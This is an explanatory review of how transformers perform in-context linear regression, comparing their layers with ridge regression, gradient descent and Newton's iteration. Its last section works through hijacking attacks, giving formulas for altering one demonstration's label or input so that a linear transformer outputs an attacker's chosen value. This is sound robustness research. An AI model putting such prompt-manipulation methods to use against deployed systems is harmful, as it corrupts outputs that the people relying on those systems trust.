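On noiseless prompts, any well-trained model will agree with OLS, and the same reasoning explains this pattern on noisy ones. Let σ² be the noise variance and τ² the variance of w's coordinates. Given the demonstrations, the probability of a candidate w is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²))

The most probable w therefore minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge regression objective with λ = σ²/τ². The posterior over w is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and predicting with the mean gives the lowest expected squared error.

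Now let b be this Bayes-optimal prediction, f the prediction of any other method that sees the same prompt, and y the correct answer. Then

E[(f − y)²] = E[(b − y)²] + E[(f − b)²]

The cross term vanishes because y − b averages to zero for any given prompt. The last term is the mean squared difference between the predictions of f and those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it equals the loss of f minus the lowest possible loss. If training brings a transformer's loss within 0.001 of that minimum, the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of ridge regression will be at most 0.001. The same is true of any predictor with that loss, including a lookup table.

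Two predictors with equal errors can make different predictions, but by the same equation, not if one of them is optimal. OLS is optimal on Garg and colleagues' noiseless prompts, so with 20 or more demonstrations, the transformer's error is also the squared difference between its predictions and those of OLS.

If transformers match least squares because training pushes them towards the optimal predictor, training on a different distribution of tasks should make them match a different algorithm. Garg and colleagues found this when they trained a transformer on tasks whose weight vectors had only 3 nonzero coordinates out of 20. With 10 demonstrations, the transformer had an error of 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a version of least squares whose penalty pushes weights to exactly zero. OLS doesn't exploit the zeros and would have an expected error of 0.5. *In-Context Learning Through the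 Bayesian Prism* reports that large transformers imitate the Bayes-optimal predictor across a range of linear and nonlinear tasks, wherever researchers can calculate it.

Agreement with OLS or ridge regression on these prompts therefore rules out methods that are far from optimal, including one gradient step, but it cannot show which algorithm the transformer uses.

### Smaller models and the contents of late layers

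Small models are more informative because they cannot reach the optimum. On noiseless prompts, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer transformers were closest to one step of gradient descent, models with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with 8 or more layers matched OLS. Widening the vectors inside the model produced a similar transition on 16-dimensional problems.

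Optimality can't explain the ridge-like stage, since the best penalty on noiseless data is zero. These models might compute something like ridge regression, or they might run gradient descent and stop early, which gives similar predictions. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't include gradient descent with two, three or four steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) addresses this by comparing successive layers with successive steps of a method faster than gradient descent.

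Calling the one-layer model's behavior "gradient descent" overstates the match. Akyürek and colleagues say that gradient descent fits poorly in absolute terms, though better than the other candidates. Their prompts alternate inputs and labels, and in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments a model needed its first layer to bring each input and its label together, which leaves a one-layer model with no layer for the gradient step.

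Akyürek and colleagues looked for evidence about internal steps by training probes, small networks that try to predict a chosen quantity from a transformer's activations. On 4-dimensional problems, they probed a 16-layer model for Xᵀy (the sum of the yᵢxᵢ) and for the OLS weights. They could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12. They recovered Xᵀy much less accurately from a control transformer, which was trained with one fixed w and so had nothing to learn from its prompts.

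Finding Xᵀy early and the OLS weights later fits a computation that first sums up the demonstrations and then solves for w. This order is compatible with both OLS and gradient descent, because OLS multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse matrix and the first step of gradient descent is proportional to Xᵀy. The presence of the weights at all is harder to reconcile with von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which stores only the remaining errors at each position. Even this evidence is tentative, because the probes worked best when they were nonlinear, and a nonlinear probe may do some of the computation itself. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the transformer uses the quantity to make its prediction.

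### How many training tasks produce the match

In the experiments so far, nearly every training prompt had a new w. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed list of M vectors and used only those for training, with new inputs and noise each time. This separates two predictors that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Ridge regression is still optimal for a new Gaussian w, but the optimal predictor for the training data is now a weighted average of the M vectors on the list. The weight of each vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ is proportional to

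exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²/(2σ²))

so vectors that fit the demonstrations well dominate the average. Raventós and colleagues trained an 8-layer GPT-2 model on 8-dimensional problems with up to 16 input-output pairs and compared it with both predictors.

With up to about 64 vectors in the list, the transformer behaved like the weighted average, predicting very well on vectors from the list and badly on new ones. With more vectors, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better on new vectors than the weighted average did.

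Raventós and colleagues then tested the effect of more training. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors, it moved the transformer towards the weighted average, as expected, since the weighted average has the lowest loss on the training data. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the transformer towards ridge regression, even though the weighted average would have had a lower training loss. The threshold marks this change of direction. Performance on new vectors had already improved a great deal below the threshold, which is consistent with Garg and colleagues' success with 10,000 vectors.

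These results complicate the Bayes-optimal explanation. Above the threshold, the transformer matches ridge regression even though ridge regression is not optimal for its training data, so the loss alone doesn't explain the match. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the match could arise because the transformer can only store a blurred version of the list. They replaced each vector in the list with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the best performance on new vectors. The transformer still did better than the resulting predictor.

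So something about the architecture or the training favours a general method over a long list. Making the smaller model larger raised the threshold, and penalising large weights during training lowered it, as we would expect if spare capacity makes the list easier to store. We can't tell from these results how the transformer computes ridge regression, because a method based on gradient descent could produce the same transition.

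*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a single linear attention layer can be trained effectively on a small number of independent tasks, and that the trained layer has error close to that of optimally tuned ridge regression. The second guarantee must depend on the setting, since on the noiseless test bed the best layer has much higher error than OLS.

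### One model, several penalties

Ridge regression with a fixed penalty is not the best method when the noise level varies between prompts. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that transformers can express least squares, ridge regression and Lasso, and that a single transformer can choose between such algorithms according to the prompt. In one construction, the transformer sets aside some demonstrations, runs ridge regression with several penalties on the rest, and uses the penalty whose predictions best match the labels it set aside, as statisticians often do. The proofs replace softmax with ReLU, which sets negative attention scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

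Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that approximates ridge regression by gradient descent. It uses L + 1 layers to approximate L gradient steps on the relevant loss, and they show that the approximation error grows only in proportion to L. Its predictions would approximately match those of ridge regression even though its layers carry out gradient descent, so the two names don't always refer to rival theories.

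They also trained standard transformers on a mixture of prompts, half with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and half with 0.5. A single model came close to the optimal error at both noise levels and beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Models trained at only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other. This rules out a fixed penalty, but it doesn't show that the trained model selects an algorithm as the construction does. The Bayes-optimal predictor for such a mixture averages the two ridge predictions, giving more weight to the noise level that better explains the demonstrations. A transformer that learned this average would also do well at both levels.

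### Where the precision stops

If a transformer solved least squares, its error on noiseless prompts should fall to the computer's rounding error. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, a 2024 workshop abstract by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, reported that the mean squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, even with enough demonstrations to determine w. That is far above rounding error and nine orders of magnitude worse than simple gradient descent.

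The full paper, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025), revised this number. On 5-dimensional problems, its deepest transformers reach an error of about 10⁻⁸, still almost a million times that of gradient descent. Both comparisons put gradient descent near 10⁻¹⁴, roughly the square of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy a transformer reaches evidently depends on its size and on the problem, but in both comparisons it falls well short of gradient descent's.

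Much of what Liu and colleagues found favours the view that the transformer runs the same algorithm imprecisely rather than a different one. The workshop abstract reports that transformers had trouble learning to multiply numbers precisely, even when that was the whole task. Gradient descent and closed-form least squares both need multiplication, so a transformer that learned either one would give inexact answers. The 2025 paper attributes the imprecision to softmax attention and the noise of training. It also describes an architecture that can express gradient descent but plateaus under standard training, so a plateau does not show that a model cannot express gradient descent.

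A small calculation shows how imprecise gradient descent would behave. Suppose each step adds an error δ to the estimate of w along one direction, where the inputs' variation is s. The distance e from the correct value then changes at each step to

(1 − ηs)e + δ

and settles at δ/(ηs). On the standard test bed, s can be around 0.1 and a good step size is about 2/3, so an error of 0.001 per step would settle at about 0.015. More steps would not reduce it. If the errors shrank along with e, however, the estimate would keep improving, so a plateau suggests errors of a fixed size.

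There are also good reasons to think the transformers use a different algorithm. Training only optimizes accuracy on typical prompts, and once the squared error is 10⁻⁵, further improvement can lower the loss by at most 10⁻⁵. A transformer could reach that level with a formula that approximates least squares on typical inputs but can't correct the remaining error. Gradient descent can continue to 10⁻¹⁴ because each step uses the remaining error to improve the solution. Whatever the cause of the plateau, these transformers can't be used as least squares solvers when an exact solution is needed.

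A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that gradient descent reaches 10⁻¹⁴ only after enough steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The plateau therefore rules out exact equivalence with OLS but is only weak evidence against an approximate version of either algorithm. Unusual prompts are a better test, because small arithmetic errors should stay fairly small when the inputs change moderately, whereas an approximation fitted to typical inputs could fail badly. Garg and colleagues' results on shifted prompts provide such a test, as do attacks that deliberately alter the demonstrations.

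## Do the layers of a standard transformer follow gradient descent or a faster method?

A well-trained transformer's final prediction is close to that of OLS whatever method it uses, but its middle layers may reveal the method. If the model improves its answer step by step, earlier layers should contain rougher answers, and the speed of improvement will depend on the method. Fu, Chen and colleagues used this idea in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* to argue that standard transformers use a much faster method than gradient descent.

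Fu and colleagues trained the same 12-layer GPT-2 model on the same task as Garg and colleagues, then froze it. Normally a linear readout turns the last layer's vector at the query's position into a prediction. Fu and colleagues trained a separate readout for every layer, which gave them 12 predictions per prompt. These predictions became more accurate from layer to layer. For each layer, they then found how many steps of a known iterative method most resembled it.

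### Newton's iteration

The main alternative to gradient descent in this comparison is Newton's iteration, which approximates the inverse of a matrix using only multiplication and subtraction. Write G for XᵀX, the matrix that OLS has to invert. The method starts from M₀ = αG, where α is a small positive number, and repeats

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖGMₖ

Its estimate of the weights after k steps is wₖ = MₖXᵀy. Multiplying the update by G and subtracting it from the identity gives

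I − Mₖ₊₁G = (I − MₖG)²

On noiseless prompts, Xᵀy equals Gw, so the remaining error w − wₖ is (I − MₖG)w. Each step therefore squares the fraction of the error remaining along each eigenvector of G, whereas gradient descent multiplies that fraction by the same constant at every step.

In the worked example, the eigenvalues of G are 3 along (1,1) and 1 along (1,−1), the direction that converges slowest. If Newton's iteration starts from G/9, it has the right answer along (1,1) immediately, and 8/9 of the error remains along (1,−1). The table compares it with gradient descent with step size 1 along this slow direction:

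| Steps | Gradient descent, fraction of error left | Newton's iteration, fraction of error left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.624 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.132 | 0.023 |

Newton's iteration trails gradient descent for three steps because squaring a number close to 1 barely changes it. A sixth step would leave 0.0005 of the error, compared with 0.088 for gradient descent. Better settings (a step size of 1.5 for gradient descent and a start from G/5 for Newton's iteration) speed up both methods, but Newton's iteration still overtakes gradient descent at the fourth step.

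Each extra Newton step doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error. With the settings in the table, matching ten Newton steps takes about 300 gradient steps. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue of G divided by the smallest. To reach an error of ε, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε), while Newton's iteration needs a number proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε). Newton's iteration is a second-order method, which means it uses both the gradient of the loss and its curvature, which G describes.

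### Which steps the layers resemble

To compare two predictors, Fu and colleagues list each one's errors on a prompt after one demonstration, after two, and so on up to 40. They take the cosine similarity of the two lists and average it over prompts. A score of 1 means that, on every prompt, one list is a positive multiple of the other. For four layers, the table shows how many steps of each method match best, with the score in brackets. One of the methods is conjugate gradient. Like gradient descent, it multiplies G only by vectors, but it chooses each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones.

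| Layer | Newton's iteration | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | 1 (0.870) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | 50 (0.905) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 (0.994) | about 900 (0.986) |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grows exponentially, and some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers agree with OLS, to which all three methods converge. Gradient descent was scored only at 1 step, 50 steps, 100 steps and so on, so the entries for layers 3 and 5 understate how well it can match those layers.

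Newton's method takes twenty steps here, though it nearly solved the worked example in five, because the scores cover prompts of every length, including those with about 20 demonstrations in 20 dimensions. For those prompts, G is often nearly singular, so every iterative method is slow along some direction.

The short prompts also make high scores easy to get. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, no method can recover the part of w that lies outside the span of the inputs, so all three leave the same error there. Any method close to convergence will therefore score close to 1. The score for layer 9 rises only from 0.985 to 0.986 between roughly 700 and 1,300 gradient steps, so the number of steps that best matches a late layer is very imprecise.

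The scores don't favour Newton's iteration either, since conjugate gradient scores at least as high at every layer from 3 to 9. The argument for a second-order method depends on the step counts. The count for Newton's iteration rises by about the same amount per layer, whereas the count for conjugate gradient rises faster and faster. The argument is persuasive only if we expect each layer to do a fixed number of steps. Fu and colleagues also found a linear trend for BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients, so they claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

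Ding and colleagues showed that, with a causal mask, the gradient descent construction converges to the result of online gradient descent. The trained GPT-2 model has such a mask, but its score with online gradient descent is only 0.806, compared with 0.957 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.991 for Newton's iteration. Training evidently doesn't produce the constructed weights with a mask added.

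### Stretched inputs

When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, κ is large and gradient descent slows down. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on this kind of ill-conditioned data, with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. They drew a new random orientation for every prompt so that no single preconditioning matrix would work for all of them.

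The transformer's performance still closely matched that of about 21 Newton steps, as it did on ordinary data, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A 12-layer model that took one gradient step per layer could not have come close to this performance, nor could a model that used a preconditioner fixed during training, as the single-layer linear transformer does.

However, the training prompts had the same stretched distribution as the test prompts. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a method that works on ill-conditioned data, but not how a model trained on ordinary Gaussian inputs would respond to such data.

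### Can a transformer express Newton's iteration?

Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can compute k Newton steps exactly, using vectors whose size is proportional to the dimension d. Each position stores its input x and the product Mx, so the transformer never writes out the full matrix M. In one layer, attention subtracts half of MGMx from Mx, and the MLP doubles the result to give the Newton update, (2M − MGM)x. Three layers at the start set up M₀, and five at the end combine the approximate inverse with the labels and make the prediction.

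The proof uses ReLU attention without a causal mask, so it doesn't directly cover the GPT-2 model. There are also two reasons to think the trained model works differently. With 12 layers, the construction has room for only four Newton steps, whereas the trained model resembles about 20. The construction also doesn't use the labels until its final layers, so a linear readout from a middle layer would have no label information to base predictions on. In the trained model, such readouts keep improving from layer 3 onwards.

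*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention is also enough for Newton's method. Two linear attention layers, each with two heads and a width of 4d, can perform one Newton step. An earlier construction for looped transformers needed 13 layers per step.

They also consider a family of methods that raise the remaining error to the n-th power at each step instead of squaring it:

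I − Mₖ₊₁G = (I − MₖG)ⁿ

With n = 2, this is Newton's iteration. Three Newton steps raise the error to the eighth power, and so does a single step with n = 8. A layer that appears to do three Newton steps might therefore be doing one step of a higher-order method.

Giannou and colleagues extend their construction to logistic regression, where the labels are −1 or 1 and the solution has no closed form. Their transformer needs only about log log(1/ε) layers to reach an error of ε, but its width grows as 1/ε⁸. Each tenfold reduction in error would multiply the width by 100 million, so we can learn little from this proof about transformers of practical size.

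### GD++ is already a faster method

Von Oswald and colleagues, the main proponents of the gradient descent theory, found that their deeper linear transformers resembled GD++, which differs from plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs between gradient steps. In the worked example, a GD++ transformation with γ = 1/6 changes the eigenvalues of G from 3 and 1 to 0.75 and 0.69. The best gradient step after this transformation leaves less than 4% of the error, compared with half on the original inputs.

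Repeating the transformation makes the eigenvalues more and more alike. The derivative of the new eigenvalue, v(1 − γv)², with respect to v is zero at v = 1/(3γ), so if all the eigenvalues are within a small fraction δ of that value, the new ones will be within a fraction of about ¾δ² of a common value. The spread roughly squares with each layer, as the error does in Newton's iteration.

GD++ can thus reach a second-order rate if each layer has a suitable γ, but these values are fixed after training, so they won't suit every prompt equally well. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's iteration, and they count this as support for their own view. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because both describe deeper models that correct for curvature and outperform plain gradient descent.

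Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for this in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained a linear, attention-only transformer to fill in missing blocks of low-rank matrices, a task that includes predicting a single number, as in regression. They multiplied out the trained weights to get the model's update rule, which was the same in all three computational settings they studied. They proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate when the model can use all the data at once. Because the rule comes from the weights, this result doesn't depend on matching layers to steps. However, researchers can't multiply out the weights of a softmax transformer in the same way.

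### Could the readout be doing the work?

Retraining the readout might make gradient descent look faster than it is. Layers add to the residual stream without necessarily erasing what earlier layers wrote, so a readout might combine several intermediate answers into one that is better than any of them. In the worked example, gradient descent predicts 4.33 after one step and 4.22 after two. Three times the second prediction minus twice the first is exactly 4, the OLS answer. A model that stored both predictions would appear to have reached the OLS answer in two steps, although it had only run gradient descent.

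This effect is limited because no linear combination of the first k gradient descent estimates can fit the demonstrations better than k steps of conjugate gradient. If every layer took one gradient step, a readout at layer 9 could do at most about as well as nine conjugate gradient steps, but layer 9 resembles 37 steps. The readout can't explain that difference, though it might explain the early layers, since layers 3, 4 and 5 resemble only one, two and four conjugate gradient steps.

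Fu and colleagues also trained a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input one step at a time, on the same task. With retrained readouts, its first layer predicted as well as its last, so retraining readouts does not by itself make later layers look better. But, as with probes, later layers may not use the information a readout extracts.

Liu and colleagues avoided retrained readouts by training a separate model for each depth, up to 64 layers, on prompts with 20 demonstrations in 5 dimensions. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps did, which agrees with the results from the readouts. The gains then shrank until 64 layers were hardly better than 32. However, Akyürek and colleagues found that models of different depths resemble different algorithms, so a separately trained 5-layer model may not do the same thing as the first five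 layers of a 12-layer model.

Giannou and colleagues also trained models of different depths on linear regression. The results depended significantly on whether the models had layer normalisation, which neither gradient descent nor Newton's method includes. They also report that trained transformers seemed to outperform Newton's method in the first few layers, so Newton's method does not exactly describe what the layers do.

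In *AlgoFormer*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) consider it unverified that standard multi-layer transformers perform algorithms exactly. They instead build the structure of an algorithm into their model. The first block prepares the data, the second runs repeatedly with the same weights, and the third produces the answer. They average the training loss over different numbers of repetitions and report that the trained model also works with more repetitions than it was trained with. A standard transformer can't be tested this way because it has no block trained to run repeatedly.

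### Interventions on the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses a quantity by changing the model's activations and observing the effect on its output. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) does this for linear regression with a single slope w. The researchers first decoded w from the model's activations. They then fitted a map from w and w² to the activations and used it to replace the encoded slope with a different one. The model's outputs changed to match the new slope.

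This goes further than a probe, since it indicates that the model uses its estimate of w. But it doesn't show how the model computed that estimate. With one input dimension, G is a single number, so one gradient step with step size N/G gives the OLS answer exactly.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports an ablation of a small trained model with linear attention. The paper gives a construction in which one cell of the model's output approximates the least squares prediction. When the researchers set all the output weights to zero except the one for that cell, the predictions for 100 queries remained almost identical to those of least squares. This supports the closed-form construction over one that spreads the answer across many cells. Since the ablation changes only the output weights, it gives weaker evidence about how the model calculates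 that cell's value.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studies where deeper models represent the task. Its experiments include a 16-layer transformer trained on noisy 6-dimensional regression with a fixed set of weight vectors. The paper defines a task vector as the average activation for one training task on long prompts, minus the average over all tasks.

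On prompts from training tasks, the activations in their synthetic experiments are close to a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights that approximate each task's probability given the prompt. This fits the behaviour that Raventós and colleagues observed in models with few training tasks. On new tasks, the models use statistics of the prompt, which for regression means the ridge solution. They encode these statistics in a part of the activation space that is nearly perpendicular to the task vectors and emerges only when the training tasks are diverse enough.

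Yan and colleagues find that a single model can both recognise old tasks and fit new ones. Their analysis treats the ridge solution as something the model extracts from the prompt, but it would apply equally whether the layers computed that solution by GD++, Newton's iteration or another fast method.

Interventions on activations need controls too. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that replacing part of the activations can steer a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that part. In their experiments on a language model, they therefore also replaced the complementary part and random parts of the same size. Replacing the part they had identified restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost on corrupted prompts, while replacing its complement restored none. A regression study claiming to have found Newton's matrix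 M in the activations would need similar controls. It would also have to show that changing M in one layer alters the next layer's M as the update formula predicts.

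## How can one altered demonstration control gradient descent and least squares?

We can use corrupted prompts to test whether a transformer runs a known algorithm only if we know how that algorithm responds to them. The formulas for one-step gradient descent and OLS are simple enough that we can work out their responses exactly.

### Hijacking attacks

Anwar and colleagues study hijacking attacks, in which an attacker changes some of the demonstrations to make a model output a chosen value, y_bad, for an unchanged query. A feature attack changes only an input xᵢ, a label attack changes only a label yᵢ, and a joint attack changes both. They call an attack on k demonstrations a k-token attack, even for standard transformers, where each demonstration takes up two tokens.

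The targeted attack error is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and y_bad, so a low value means the attack worked. The ground-truth error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. If an attack makes the prediction badly wrong but not close to y_bad, both errors are high. Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, where the attacker tries to get past a language model's safety filters and any unsafe response counts as a success.

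This attacker sees the whole prompt, including the query, and can make changes of any size. For the attacks below, they also know the model's weights.

### One demonstration controls a linear transformer

Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer output any value by replacing one demonstration. The theorem covers models trained by gradient flow from the initialisation in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, and it holds at every point in training. To produce a target output y_bad, the attacker can either draw the new demonstration's input from a Gaussian and calculate its label, or choose any nonzero label and calculate the input. With a Gaussian query, either method produces exactly y_bad with probability 1.

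The proof starts from the model's prediction. With this initialisation, the weights that would add other kinds of sums to the prediction stay at zero throughout training. At time t, the prediction for a prompt with M demonstrations is therefore

ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·v), where v = W(t) x_query

The matrix W(t) changes during training and ends up as Γ⁻¹, the preconditioner of the optimal layer. Suppose the attacker replaces the first demonstration with (x_adv, y_adv). Setting ŷ equal to y_bad and moving the untouched demonstrations to the right-hand side gives

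y_adv (x_adv·v) = R, where R = M y_bad − Σᵢ≥₂ yᵢ (xᵢ·v)

The attacker can calculate R, so only the product on the left is left to choose. A label attack keeps the input and sets

y_adv = R / (x_adv·v)

A feature attack keeps the label and uses an input that points along v:

x_adv = R v / (y_adv ‖v‖²)

These formulas fail only if v is zero, the input in the label attack is perpendicular to v, or the label in the feature attack is zero. Since W(t) is never the zero matrix, random Gaussian vectors avoid the first two cases with probability 1. Which demonstration the attacker replaces doesn't matter, because the model has no information about positions.

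The attack works throughout training, but the change it requires gets smaller as the model learns to use its demonstrations. If the initial weights are small, v starts out short and the attacker needs a very large label or input at first.

The theorem depends on a special initialisation, but Anwar and colleagues found that its formulas also work on linear transformers trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They attribute the weakness to the learned algorithm, which cannot identify and remove outliers. The model adds each demonstration's product to the sum without comparing that demonstration with the others.

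### One label also controls least squares

OLS has the same weakness to label attacks. We can write its prediction as a weighted sum of the labels:

ŷ = Σᵢ hᵢyᵢ, where hᵢ = x_queryᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

The weights hᵢ depend on the inputs and the query but not on the labels. Raising label i by some amount therefore raises the prediction by hᵢ times that amount, and the attacker reaches y_bad with

y_adv = yᵢ + (y_bad − ŷ)/hᵢ

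Changing one label is enough to control the prediction whenever hᵢ is not zero. Ridge regression and gradient descent with any number of steps are also linear in the labels, so a successful label attack on a transformer would not show which of these methods it uses. To distinguish them, we would have to measure how much each label affects the prediction.

In one-step gradient descent, the weight of label i is (η/N)(xᵢ·x_query), which involves only that demonstration's input and the query, whereas in OLS the weight depends on the query and all the demonstration inputs. OLS in effect writes the query as a linear combination of the demonstration inputs, using the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, and then sums the labels weighted by those coefficients.

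Feature attacks on OLS are more complicated because changing an input also changes XᵀX. Suppose that the labels are noiseless and that the other demonstrations determine w without the attacked one. Let A be XᵀX for those other demonstrations. If the attacked demonstration has input x_adv and label yᵢ, the standard formula for updating an inverse matrix gives

ŷ = w·x_query + (x_queryᵀA⁻¹x_adv)(yᵢ − w·x_adv) / (1 + x_advᵀA⁻¹x_adv)

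The numerator grows at most with the square of the length of x_adv, and so does the denominator. The prediction therefore stays bounded however long the attacker makes the input. Maximising and minimising this expression shows that the prediction always lies between the two values

½ (w·x_query ± ‖y‖ √(x_queryᵀA⁻¹x_query))

where y contains all the labels, including the attacked demonstration's. So the second half of the theorem has no equivalent for OLS. An attacker who changes one input can make a linear transformer output anything, but can move OLS only within a limited range.

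### The worked example under attack

In the worked example, the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) have labels 1, 2 and 3, and the correct answer for the query (2,1) is 4. Suppose an attacker wants one-step gradient descent to predict 10. With a step size of 1, its prediction is (2y₁ + y₂ + 3y₃)/3, so the attacker must raise the sum in brackets from 13 to 30. The table lists several ways to do this by changing one demonstration, and the OLS prediction for each altered prompt.

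| Change to the prompt | One-step gradient descent | OLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.33 | 4 |
| Label 1 becomes 9.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Label 2 becomes 19 | 10 | 4 |
| Label 3 becomes 8.67 | 10 | 9.67 |
| Input 1 becomes (7.6, 3.8) | 10 | 0.31 |
| Input 1 becomes (2, 1) and label 1 becomes 3.8 | 10 | 3.83 |

The OLS weights in this example are 1, 0 and 1, since the query (2,1) is the sum of the first and third inputs. OLS therefore predicts y₁ + y₃, and the second label has no effect. To make OLS predict 10, the attacker could change label 1 to 7 or label 3 to 9.

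Attacking label 2 also shows how far gradient descent has run. When label 2 is 19, gradient descent predicts 10 after one step, 8 after two, 6.67 after three and 4.16 after ten. The attack will have almost as little effect on a method that runs gradient descent nearly to convergence as it has on OLS.

The feature attack moves the two algorithms' predictions in opposite directions. The new input is 3.8 times the query, and its label is still 1. Gradient descent multiplies the label by the dot product of the input and the query, which has risen from 2 to 19, so the longer input raises its prediction. OLS fits its weights to all three demonstrations. To give a label near 1 for an input of 3.8 times the query, the weights must predict about 1/3.8, or 0.26, for the query. The other two demonstrations raise this prediction only slightly, to 0.31.

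This attack makes OLS less accurate without hijacking it. The squared distance from its prediction to the correct answer rises from 0 to about 14, and the squared distance to the attacker's target rises from 36 to about 94. No change to a single input can make OLS predict 10 here, because the bound limits the prediction to at most 6.18.

In the last row of the table, the attacker replaces the first demonstration with a copy of the query whose label, 3.8, is almost correct. The OLS prediction barely changes, but gradient descent still predicts 10. Even with the correct label of 4, gradient descent would predict 10.33, because a longer input distorts its prediction, as in the earlier rescaling example. OLS refits the weights, and a correct demonstration leaves them unchanged.

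### How large does the change have to be?

The theorem guarantees that an attack exists but not that anyone would overlook it. On the standard test bed, with 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations, the trained linear transformer predicts

ŷ = (1/61) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

because 40 × 1.525 = 61. To move the prediction by 5, the attacker has to change one of the terms in the sum by 305. The dot product of a random input and the query has a typical size of √20, or about 4.5, so the label has to change by about 68. Labels also have a typical size of 4.5, which makes the altered label some 15 times larger than normal.

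An attacker can make a smaller change to the input than to the label, because the input can point directly at the query. An input of length 15, about 3.4 times the typical length, is then enough. A joint attack can change both the label and the input, making each only about 1.85 times its typical size.

The same calculation for OLS gives a typical hᵢ of about 0.16, so changing a label by 31 moves the prediction by 5. OLS is thus more than twice as sensitive to a single label as the linear transformer, although it is far more accurate on clean prompts. The table compares the two, using typical sizes throughout:

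| Attack that moves the prediction by 5 | Linear transformer | OLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change one label | by about 68 | by about 31 |
| Change one input | to a length of about 15 | ordinary length is enough |
| Copy the query and give it a false label | label of about 15 | label wrong by about 9.5 |

Against OLS, the attacker can use an input of ordinary length that points partly towards the query and partly against w. The correct label for such an input would be very negative, so the label already in the prompt is badly wrong. But when the correct answer is near zero, no input can push the prediction much beyond 15 in either direction.

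Anwar and colleagues attacked OLS numerically, taking 1,000 gradient steps on the altered entries with a learning rate of 0.01. They found attacks on a single label much less successful than attacks on a single input. This seems to conflict with the formula, by which altering one label is always enough. The search probably stopped too early. If each step follows the gradient of the squared error on one prompt, then for a typical hᵢ, 1,000 steps close only about 40% of the gap to y_bad. The paper describes its comparison as one at a fixed compute budget, so the result measures how hard it is to find the attack by this method, not whether OLS can resist it.

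These changes are very different from the best-known attacks on image classifiers, which alter an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies an in-context version of those attacks, in which the demonstrations stay clean and the attacker may shift the query by a limited distance to make the transformer misclassify it. In regression, shifting the query adds little error. Moving it by 1.4, about a third of its typical length, can change the linear transformer's prediction by 5, but the correct answer changes by about as much.

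Hijacking attacks are closer to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that an algorithm learns from. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) limits the attacker's energy budget and derives the best single data point for changing one chosen regression coefficient. The limit makes it useful to ask how much damage an attacker can do, because an unlimited label attack on OLS or on a linear transformer can always do any amount of damage.

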